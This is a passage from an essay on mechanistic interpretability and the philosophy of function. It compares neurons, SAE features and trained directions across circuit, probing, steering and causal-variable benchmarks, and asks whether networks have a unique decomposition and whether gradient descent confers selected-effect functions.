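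SAE features still had a small lead, which came from the method of scoring parts. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a part's activity in small steps from its value on one sentence of the pair to its value on the other, and averages the slope of the output along the way. This took ten backward passes through the model, and the estimates can be noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which Jafari and colleagues developed at the same time and which needs only one pass:

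score(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

v(x) is the part's activity on a sentence, v(x′) is its activity on the other sentence of the pair, and m is the model's raw score for the right verb minus its raw score for the wrong one. RelP computes the slope ∂m/∂v on a simplified copy of the model that keeps the attention patterns, the normalisation and the curved part of each neuron's nonlinearity fixed at their current values. RelP uses this copy only to choose the parts, and the tests use the original model.

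RelP also needs a correction because neurons in Llama multiply two weighted sums of the same input. If a neuron computes 3x × 2x = 6x² and x is 1, its activity is 6 but its slope is 12, so multiplying the input by the slope gives 12, twice the neuron's activity. RelP halves the slope at every such multiplication, and the scores then add up to the model's output.

With RelP, about 200 neurons passed both checks almost perfectly. SAE features gained much less from RelP, so the gap between them and neurons closed. Neurons also did well when Arora and colleagues chose the parts without using the paired sentences, and when they replaced activity with zero instead of an average. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, measuring before the down-projection again gave much smaller circuits. Neurons in these models came close to the SAE features or stayed competitive with them, a slightly weaker result than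 in Llama.

The same neurons lost the comparison under one scoring method and tied under the other, so a test of this kind measures a unit together with the method for finding the important ones. The figure of 200 covers only the neurons that help distinguish singular from plural. The model needs other neurons to know that it should produce a verb at all, but a neuron that signals "a verb comes next" would be equally active for "The parent" and "The parents", so v(x) − v(x′) would be zero and RelP would leave it out.

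Even a small circuit can be hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them. When they selected connections as well as neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. The automatic descriptions were also a problem. One neuron in a circuit for the "secretaries" pattern has strongly negative activity on plural subjects, but the description of its negative activity was about "direct references to objects or concepts".

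They studied particular neurons by repeating Lindsey and colleagues' experiment on the capital of the state containing Dallas, with neurons in place of transcoder features. They found 257 influential neurons, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions by hand, and sorted these into six groups. Changing the activity of five groups changed the model's answer as expected from their labels, but changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer. Changing a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the answer from the capital to the name of the state in most of 50 such questions. The layer 23 result is better evidence of a function than a low count of parts, because it connects one neuron to one step of the task.

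### Predicting a property of the text

If SAE features correspond to the concepts a model uses, a probe that reads only a few of them should learn quickly and be hard to mislead. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B.

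For each dataset, the researchers trained a classifier on the SAE features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They compared it with five standard methods that use the raw activations, including logistic regression, which learns a single direction. Trying many SAEs and reporting the best test result would have favoured SAEs, so they chose one method for each dataset by its performance on validation data, first with the SAE classifiers available and then without them, and compared the two choices on new data.

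With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs did not help when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer rare, or gave some examples the wrong label. SAEs often did worse than logistic regression on data that differed systematically from the training set.

How often SAE classifiers win depends partly on the baselines they are compared with. Anthropic researchers had reported a small advantage for SAE classifiers that use a feature's highest activity anywhere in the text instead of its activity on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the highest activity, the share of datasets on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they also gave the baselines a suitable way to combine information from several tokens.

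The test favours the method that extracts the most information, which has little to do with function. The toy network's unused unit would predict snouts perfectly because its activity copies the snout input, yet it has no effect on the output. Losing the comparison is also weak evidence against SAE features, because logistic regression can combine thousands of coordinates, while an SAE classifier has only the information that the chosen features kept. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might give a classifier only a small advantage.

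Some individual failures do matter for claims about function. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99 (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random sentence with the phrase above a random one without it). On French translations its AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature was not active on the French phrase. Its automatic label was "mentions of living rooms", but "responds to the English phrase" would be more accurate.

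### Steering and detection

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on both prediction and control. It used 500 concepts from the labels of published SAE features for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that contained it, and the supervised methods learned from 144 examples. The detection test included texts that used a related word in a different sense, to catch methods that respond only to the word.

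To test steering, they gave the model ordinary instructions and intervened while it answered. Another language model then rated from 0 to 2 how well the answer included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5, while ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. An answer that is only about the Golden Gate Bridge therefore scores badly if the instruction was to write a recipe.

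| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction so that activity along it indicates a concept and adding it makes the model write about that concept. The linear probe, which is trained only to indicate the concept, was excellent at detection and nearly useless for steering. Saying that a direction "detects" a concept is therefore ambiguous, since the direction can track the concept almost perfectly without having much influence on whether the model mentions it.

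Prompting, which means writing an instruction to include the concept, clearly performed best at steering. But a prompt isn't part of the network, so it can't be the part that has a function. This makes it hard to use steering scores to determine which internal unit has a function. A high score shows that a direction is a convenient way to influence the model's output, and a low score can mean that the label is wrong.

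Wu and colleagues accept that the SAE features' poor results are at least partly due to their labels. The automatic labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract patterns, and a feature labelled "coffee" that responds to "coff" will do badly as a coffee feature. They add that supervised methods need to know the concept in advance, whereas an SAE can find concepts nobody thought to look for. However, the labels alone don't easily explain the results, because choosing SAE features with the labelled examples raised their detection score to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score.

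Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, examined the question of labels and partly reversed the result. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for SAE features of Gemma-2-9B that were active on posts with that tag and inactive on the others. They dropped features that seemed to have little effect on the output and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. Features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. In AxBench, LoRA had scored about 0.6 on this model, and the SAE features had scored between 0.14 and 0.19.

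The results aren't directly comparable, because Jørgensen and Hansen used different layers and simpler concepts, and kept only the features that matched a tag well. Prompting also scored higher with their concepts than it had in AxBench. Wu and colleagues report choosing the steering strength for each concept in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen present tuning it for each feature as a departure from that study. Better labels and a better choice of features therefore seem a more likely explanation for the higher feature scores than tuning the strength. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with randomly chosen features that kept their original labels, the scores were about as poor as in AxBench.

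When Jørgensen and Hansen removed the step that filtered features by their effect on the output, steering got only slightly worse. Features chosen only because they responded to a topic also made the model write about that topic, so their triggers and effects matched, as they did for the Arabic-script feature. This match supports a function claim better than a high score from a direction trained for steering, because nobody had adjusted the SAE's directions to produce the effect. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, and think it is more useful for checking labels than for controlling a deployed product.

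### Locating a step in the computation

The causal-variable track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) comes closest to testing claims about function. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) start from a hypothesis about the steps a model takes to solve a task. They then look for a part of the model that carries the result of one step, and test it by replacing its value with the value it has on another input.

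For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the options in one question are lettered A, B, C and D, and the third is right. In another question they are lettered P, Q, R and S, and the first is right. Replacing a part's value in the first question with its value from the second should change the answer from C to A if the part carries the position, or to P if it carries the letter. The score is the percentage of replacements that produce the predicted output.

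The benchmark compares five ways of choosing the part. The simplest is to swap the whole activation vector. A second method learns which of the vector's own coordinates to swap. A third does the same with SAE features, and a fourth with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The fifth is distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions themselves. Some of the results were as follows, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses:

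| Step and model | DAS | Coordinates | Principal components | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, Gemma-2-2B | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Letter of the answer, Gemma-2-2B | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| Continent of a city, Gemma-2-2B | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Carrying the one, Llama 3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
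| Carrying the one, Gemma-2-2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

The first two rows are for school science questions. DAS usually had the best average, though simply choosing coordinates beat it in the best layer on the answer letter. SAE features and principal components generally did no better than coordinates. Mueller and colleagues call the coordinates "neurons", but here they mostly belong to the residual stream, whose axes are not privileged. The result therefore counts against SAEs but is not direct evidence about the MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues studied.

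Swapping the whole vector got a perfect score for the letter in its best layer, so a high score doesn't require a specific part. The other tasks make it harder to score well this way. In the test on cities, swapping the continent has to change the answer to "Paris is on the continent of" without changing answers about the country and the language, so a part that changes all three answers fails half the test.

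No method convincingly located the carry in two-digit addition. In 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so a one is carried. Replacing that carry with the zero carry from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. These swaps mostly failed, and the Gemma scores were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not carry the one at all, or may represent the carry in a way that linear methods can't find.

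*MIB* became the basis of a competition, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using nonlinear functions during training improved substantially on the original results for this track. The scores from early 2025 therefore don't show the limit of what researchers can find in these activations.

### When a trained direction wins

DAS outscores coordinates, but this doesn't quite show that directions which don't lie along an axis are generally better units of analysis, as Mueller and colleagues conclude. All the methods use the hypothesis to choose among candidates, but only DAS also uses it to build the candidates, and it builds them to succeed at the same swaps that determine the score. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and treat DAS as an upper target for the unsupervised methods.

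Testing on new examples can catch a direction that fits only the old ones, but not one that works for the wrong reason every time. In the toy network, the misleading swap along (1, 1)/√2 through the extra units A and B would work for every rug and dog.

Ablation wouldn't expose this direction either. The dog has the values (1, 0) for A and B, and removing the direction changes them to (1/2, −1/2). Because B has an output weight of 6, this lowers the dog's score by 3, from 7 to 4, so the direction looks both sufficient and necessary for recognising the snout. Setting both A and B to zero removes more of the network but leaves the score at 7, which shows that the direction is neither. In a real layer, though, nobody knows in advance which larger set of coordinates to remove.

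A trained direction can also combine several parts that the network uses separately. Suppose two units both carry the position of the answer, and one later neuron reads the first unit while another reads the second. Swapping along (1, 1)/√2 changes both units together and works perfectly, although no later neuron reads that combination. The two units have functions, and the direction is a convenient way to change both.

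In defense of supervised directions, Wu, Geiger and colleagues point out that good directions can have ignored components too. Mueller and colleagues argue for swaps in general because a swap gives a part only values that it takes on some input. This is true of the value along the direction, but the combination of that value with the rest of the vector may not occur on any input, as the value of 1/2 for B shows.

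The failure to find a carry is a stronger reply, because if training could make some direction pass for any step a researcher proposes, DAS should have found one for carrying the one. It did no better than the other methods in Gemma and only modestly well in Llama, so its successes elsewhere are evidence that the layer represents those steps in a form that later layers respond to. This argument is strongest for linear searches, which can only rotate the activation space. A sufficiently flexible nonlinear function could rearrange a layer's activations until almost any proposed step lined up with one coordinate, provided the activations differed between inputs. The gains from nonlinear methods in the 2025 competition are therefore harder to interpret, and they would need evidence that the network uses the same variable when nobody intervenes.

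## Whether a network has one correct decomposition

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a strong version of the worry about nonlinear methods. DAS rotates a layer's activations before swapping coordinates, and they call any such rearrangement an alignment map. If the map can be any reversible function instead of a linear one like a rotation, every algorithm that solves the network's task passes the swap test perfectly, however the network solves it. The proof rests on five assumptions:

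- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation vector that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The argument depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Since the activations identify the input, a flexible enough map can itself calculate what the algorithm's variable should be, even if the network doesn't, and store it in the chosen coordinates. After the swap, the map can convert the result into an activation vector that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts.

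Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, in one experiment to test an algorithm for the indirect-object task. The algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. With a nonlinear map, it passed every swap test on models from Pythia, a family of open language models, even when their weights were still random. The untrained models can't do the task, so the algorithm has nothing to explain in them. With linear maps, the algorithm came close to a perfect score only on a fully trained model.

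The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but researchers may not be able to find it from limited data, and it may not work on new inputs. In another experiment, one algorithm scored only about 50% on a yes-or-no task with every type of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to maps that were too small. Allowing only linear maps avoids the trivial result, but the test then depends on the assumption that the network represents its variables linearly, and passing the test can't justify that assumption.

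### Two algorithms in one small network

Two algorithms can also pass the same tests without any flexible map. Suppose a network has three hidden units, which copy the inputs for fur, snout and tail, and

dog = ReLU(fur + snout + tail − 2)

The score is 1 if a picture has fur, a snout and a tail, and 0 otherwise. One researcher proposes that the fur and snout units together record whether the picture has both, and that the output combines this with the tail unit. Another proposes that the snout and tail units together record whether the picture has both, and that the output combines this with the fur unit.

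| Picture | Source of the swap | Units swapped | Activations afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teddy bear (1, 1, 0) | Dog (1, 1, 1) | Fur and snout | (1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Teddy bear (1, 1, 0) | Dog (1, 1, 1) | Snout and tail | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Dog (1, 1, 1) | Lizard (0, 1, 1) | Fur and snout | (0, 1, 1) | 0 |
| Dog (1, 1, 1) | Lizard (0, 1, 1) | Snout and tail | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |

Each researcher correctly predicts the results of their own swaps for every pair of pictures. In the second row, for example, the teddy bear has fur and receives "snout and tail" from the dog, so the score should be 1. Swap tests therefore can't show which pair of units is the real group.

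Both accounts fail under a different intervention. If we set the teddy bear's fur unit to 2, the sum is 2 + 1 + 0 − 2, so the score is 1 even though the bear has no tail. Both researchers would have predicted 0. The network adds three numbers and checks whether the total is more than 2. But no picture gives the fur unit a value of 2, so a researcher who trusts only interventions with values that the network produces by itself would not run this test.

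Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched in two ways:

- **Circuits first.** They ran every subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Then they tried to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by dividing its activations into a range for 0 and a range for 1. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings on average.
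- **Algorithms first.** They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could carry the intermediate steps. They found 159 placements that passed every swap test, and both algorithms had some.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

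The 159 placements are the strongest evidence because they passed interventions. The 85 circuits only had to give the right answers by themselves, and a completeness test like Wang and colleagues' would probably reject some of them for leaving out backups. The logic-gate readings only had to match the network's normal activations. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different places. By this standard the two accounts of the dog network are incompatible, although both accurately summarize the same sum on every picture. Some of the competing explanations may likewise be accurate summaries of the same computation.

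It's unclear how far this carries over to large models. The number of explanations fell as networks learned more tasks at once, up to about four, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. A language model learns a huge number of tasks, so it might also have fewer explanations. But Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Preferring the explanation with the fewest parts didn't single one out either.

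### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can train several dictionaries on the same layer and compare them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds the network's true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit can be split into smaller ones).

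To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If adding a feature improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it made them worse, the smaller SAE already represented the same information, which was now included twice. Many features added new information. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had nothing similar.

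One test of whether SAE features can be broken down further was to train a second SAE, with only 2,304 features, on the 49,152 feature directions of a first. The second SAE used about four of its features to rebuild each direction. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the features of a small SAE trained directly on the model's activations.

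Small dictionaries therefore leave things out, while large ones contain features that seem to be combinations. The evidence for combinations is weaker, partly because the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. Also, we can write the Einstein direction as a sum, but researchers would have to intervene on the model to show that it builds the direction from those parts, or that later layers respond to the parts separately. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they say they don't know whether canonical units exist.

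### Dictionaries with different random seeds

Even at a fixed size, a dictionary depends on the random seed used in training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed that sets the initial weights. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights gave the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means that two vectors point the same way).

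For an MLP layer of a small Pythia model, two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained from different seeds, had 42% of their features in common. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, they shared 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The unmatched features were harder to describe on average, but some were clear, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trains only one SAE will therefore miss some interpretable features.

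It's easy to see how this can happen when a feature has more than one dimension. Suppose a model represents compass headings as points on a circle, all headings are equally common, and an SAE has four features to cover them. It could learn directions for north, east, south and west, or for northeast, southeast, southwest and northwest. A heading 30° east of north has these activations:

| Dictionary | Active features |
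|---|---|
| North, east, south, west | north 0.87, east 0.50 |
| Northeast, southeast, southwest, northwest | northeast 0.97, northwest 0.26 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every heading exactly, with the same average total activity of 4/π, or about 1.27. Their training losses are therefore identical, and the random seed determines which one the SAE learns. The claim "this feature detects north" can be true of a feature in the first dictionary, but the second has no feature that it could describe.

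SAEs trained from different random seeds can learn more of the same features under some training conditions. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased this overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. The overlap was also greater for SAEs trained with a penalty on activity than for the newer type that keeps only the k largest activations. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs with such a penalty, had found that more than 90% of features were shared across seeds.

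The features that change between training runs may also matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The stable features accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features reflect low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds, even though the SAEs divide them up differently. In the compass example, both dictionaries span the plane that contains the circle.

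These replies reduce the problem, but agreement between dictionaries doesn't show that they are right. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, so two SAEs could agree because they make the same mistake. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that an SAE's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee that its features are reproducible, so a researcher can't infer agreement from performance.

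### Interpretable features in random networks

Another way to choose between decompositions is to prefer the one whose parts are easiest to describe, but easily described parts also turn up in networks that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on several versions of each model with random weights, and on a control version that received a fresh random vector every time a token appeared.

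They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model described what activated each feature, then used the description to judge which marked tokens in new examples had activated it. The scores for the random networks were often close to those for the trained one, while the control scored near chance. The trained and random networks were easier to tell apart among the smallest models.

Features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens. This makes sense, because a random network still turns the same token into a similar vector each time, and language is sparse, with most words absent from most sentences. Features became less tied to particular tokens in the later layers of the trained models, but not in those of the random ones. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that average scores of this type can't show whether SAEs learn anything extra from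 trained models.

A feature in a random transformer can therefore respond reliably to one word without having a function in language prediction. The transformer is very bad at predicting text, so on Cummins's theory it has no ability for the feature to help explain, however well we can describe the feature.

### Should we expect one true set of parts?

Some researchers hope that better methods will eventually find a network's real parts. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how best to carve a network "at its joints", meaning where it naturally divides. They argue that neurons, attention heads and layers aren't these natural divisions, because individual neurons and heads respond to unrelated things and some representations seem to span several layers. Sharkey also co-wrote the paper by Leask and colleagues, so it seems possible to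 keep looking for natural divisions while thinking that SAEs haven't found them.

A realist about decomposition can read the results above as failures of current methods. The reproducible subspaces support this reading, as do findings cited in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) that circuits carry out fairly consistent algorithms across training and model sizes even when their components change. If many methods and models lead to the same structure, it is probably not a product of any one method.

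A realist could say that the true description of the dog network is the sum of three numbers, and that the two groupings are only summaries. That is a good answer, but it relies on the neurons and weights, which we already know for every network. Researchers want something simpler than the full list of weights, so the realist has to argue that there is one correct simplification. This is much harder to defend, since a simplification leaves things out and people with different purposes can leave out different things.

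Pluralists conclude that the right parts depend on the question. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) compare networks with living things, which biologists study at the level of ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells. A neuron's firing can be a basic step in explaining behaviour and can also be explained by ion channels, and neither level is more real than the other. They think we should judge decompositions by how well they help us understand causes, make predictions and intervene. Leask and colleagues similarly advise choosing an SAE's size to suit the task.

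This works well for feature splitting, but it doesn't fully deal with Méloux and colleagues' results, because they found competing explanations even when they kept the question and the level of detail the same. A pluralist has to add that several explanations can be equally good answers to the same question. Méloux and colleagues accept this as an option if explanations only need to predict and control behaviour. They give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

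However, explanations that fit every input tested so far can still lead to different predictions about a new one. If two accounts of a refusal circuit differ in this way on an unusual prompt, someone who wants to keep the model safe needs to know which is right.

### Decompositions as hypotheses

Researchers can also postpone the question of which parts are the true ones and treat each decomposition as a hypothesis to test. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops the theory behind this approach. It starts with a simple algorithm and a mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a faithful interpretation if interventions on its variables have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network. Faithfulness can also be approximate. Geiger and colleagues think claims about a network's structure can be tested very strictly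 by experiment, because researchers can measure and change every activation exactly, which nobody can do with the weather or an economy.

Hu and colleagues recommend the same approach to neurons, features and circuits. Researchers should test levels next to the one where their method gave results, because they often assume that the behaviour is organised at that level. If one neuron seems to matter, they can check whether the information survives in the rest of the layer without it, and if a pattern over many neurons seems to matter, whether a few of those neurons are enough.

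Hu and colleagues use an example from neuroscience to show how a series of interventions can rule out hypotheses. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons in a motor area on both sides of its brain are active. The activity could depend on each side alone, on two redundant copies, or on the two sides supporting each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to normal. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover during the waiting period before the movement. So either side can maintain the plan and restore the other through the connection between them, which silencing only one side could not have shown.

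The results of Sutter and colleagues are the main difficulty for this approach, because a test that every algorithm can pass can't distinguish between them. Researchers need to say in advance which alignment maps they allow and which rival hypotheses the experiment could rule out. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that researchers should state exactly what quantity they are trying to measure and which hypotheses they can't distinguish with their evidence, a set they call an equivalence class. Some hypotheses can be distinguished only with the right experiment. In the dog network, setting the fur unit to 2 separates the two groupings from the sum.

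Joshi and colleagues treat identifiability as a question about what structure the evidence can recover, not what entities exist. Hypothesis testing is therefore compatible with both realism and pluralism. A realist can hope that enough interventions will rule out all but one decomposition, while a pluralist expects several to remain.

### What happens to function claims

Cummins's definition already makes a part's function relative to an analysis of the system's ability. In the dog network, the fur and snout units jointly have the function of recording "fur and snout" relative to one analysis, and the snout and tail units have a similar function relative to another. Both claims can be true, but neither pair has a special status as the part that does the job.

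Dividing a network into parts in several ways is different from one part having several functions. Area MT, for example, contributes to seeing both motion and depth, which are different abilities. When a network that recognises dogs is divided in different ways, the ability stays the same and only the parts change.

Researchers still can't assign functions however they like. The claim that the fur and snout units recognise dogs without help from the tail unit is false, because the teddy bear has fur and a snout and scores 0. By Cummins's standards for a good analysis, the sum of three numbers is also better than either grouping. But these standards can leave ties, as with the two compass dictionaries, which are equally simple and accurate.

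Some claims hold under every adequate decomposition. The snout unit contributes to recognising dogs whichever grouping we choose, and the plane carries the compass heading whichever four directions the SAE learned. Researchers can look for these claims by repeating an analysis with other seeds, dictionary sizes and methods. If a claim holds in only some of these analyses, they can still make it, but they should name the decomposition, as in "in this SAE with 32,768 features, feature 12 detects north".

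The selected-effect theory might break some of the ties between groupings if only one grouping explains why training produced the network's weights.

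## What training selects: weights and selected-effect functions

The dog network's training history gives no reason to assign a function to "fur and snout" rather than "snout and tail". Suppose the network got its weights for fur, snout and tail from gradient descent, the usual training method. Whenever the score is wrong, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the activity of that weight's own unit. Neither pair appears in this calculation. If anything in the network has a selected-effect function, it is more likely to be a single weight or unit, or the whole sum.

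But it is unclear whether training is a kind of selection. On Millikan's definition, a part with a proper function has to be a copy or descendant of earlier parts, and the weights of a newly trained network are neither. A version of the theory that doesn't require copying is more likely to cover them.

### Selection without copying

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, proposes that a trait's function is the activity that caused its differential reproduction or its differential retention within a population. A thing that never reproduces can therefore have a function if it outlasted others in its population because of something it did. Garson argues that people accept the older theory, which requires reproduction, because it separates functions from lucky accidents, explains why a trait is there and allows for malfunction. A theory that includes retention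 also does all three, so he sees no good reason to require reproduction.

Garson's main examples come from the brain. *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (Garson 2012) describes how Hubel and Wiesel covered one eye of newborn kittens for a few months. Normally about 80% of the cells they studied in the visual cortex respond to both eyes. In these kittens, the vast majority responded only to the open eye. But kittens raised in complete darkness kept nearly normal responses to both eyes, so disuse alone doesn't explain why the covered eye lost its connections. The activity of the open eye's connections must also matter, probably because the synapses compete for a chemical that the receiving cell produces in limited amounts.

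Whole neurons also seem to compete in this way, since many die during development. Some neuroscientists think groups of neurons compete too, but Garson knows of no well-documented case.

Garson doesn't count everything that strengthens a synapse as selection. If neuron A repeatedly helps make neuron B fire, their connection can grow stronger without being favored over any other, which he calls construction. Selection requires that a synapse be strengthened or kept *over* another one. Without this restriction, nearly every synapse that grows with use would have a function, and we would learn almost nothing about the brain from the theory.

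A "population" also needs defining. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks that resisting erosion is the function of their hardness. Garson first replied that the rocks don't affect one another's survival, and his critics countered with the example of rocks that grind against each other as they roll down a mountain. In *Functions and Populations*, Garson requires that the members be of the same type and that they affect one another's prospects by using common resources. Synapses that draw on the same chemical affect one another in this way, but rocks don't use up anything that other rocks need.

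Garson offers this as a theory of biological functions and leaves artifacts aside. To apply it to a neural network is to extrapolate.

### One network and no rivals

Gradient descent repeats one update:

w ← w − η∇L

Here w is the list of the network's weights, L is the loss and η is a small step size. The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. In each step, the training program runs the network on some examples, computes the gradient and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. There is only one network, and each setting of its weights replaces the one before.

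Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training gives functions to weight configurations. Configurations that reduce prediction error are more likely to be retained, so a configuration's function depends on its role in minimizing the loss. They note that mutations are random while gradient descent changes weights in a chosen direction, but they don't think this matters, because both processes set a standard for normal and abnormal performance. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) also counts gradient descent as selection and says that including biased search does little harm.

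Garson would partly agree, since he doesn't require new synapses to form at random. But he adds that the more directed their formation is, the less there is for selection to do afterwards. Gradient descent is an extreme case because it computes which small changes would help and makes only those, which looks more like construction than selection.

The lack of a population is a more serious problem. The configurations at steps 1,000 and 1,001 never exist together, so they can't compete. A good configuration also lasts no longer than a bad one, since training replaces each one at the next step.

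A defender could answer that gradient descent gives the same result as a process that does have a population. Suppose the trainer made thousands of copies of the network, added a small random change ε to the weights of each, and then averaged the changes, weighting each by how much it reduced the loss. For small changes, L(w + ε) is approximately L(w) + ∇L · ε. If the changes to different weights are independent and each has mean 0 and variance σ², the weighted average is

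E[−(∇L · ε) ε] = −σ²∇L

which is a gradient descent step. But an ordinary training run never makes these copies, and a selected-effect function depends on what actually happened. Two networks with identical weights could then differ in their functions because one came from a population and the other didn't. That is odd, though no odder than what Millikan accepts about the accidental double.

Even if Goldstein and Levinstein are right, their answer is of limited use for finding which parts of a network have functions. Every trained configuration would have the function of lowering the loss, which doesn't distinguish one neuron's function from another's.

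### Parts that compete during training

A population of parts inside one network is more promising. Take a simplified dog network whose score is a × snout + b × fur. Its training data are a dog, which has both and should score 1, and a rug, which has only fur and should score 0:

L = ½[(a + b − 1)² + b²]

Without a snout unit, b settles at 0.5, where the dog pushes it up as hard as the rug pushes it down. If we then add a snout unit with a = 0.5, the dog's score is already 1, so only the rug changes the weights, and with η = 0.1 the next step lowers b to 0.45. The dog's score is then slightly too low, which pushes both weights up. But the rug keeps pushing b down, and training ends near a = 1 and b = 0.

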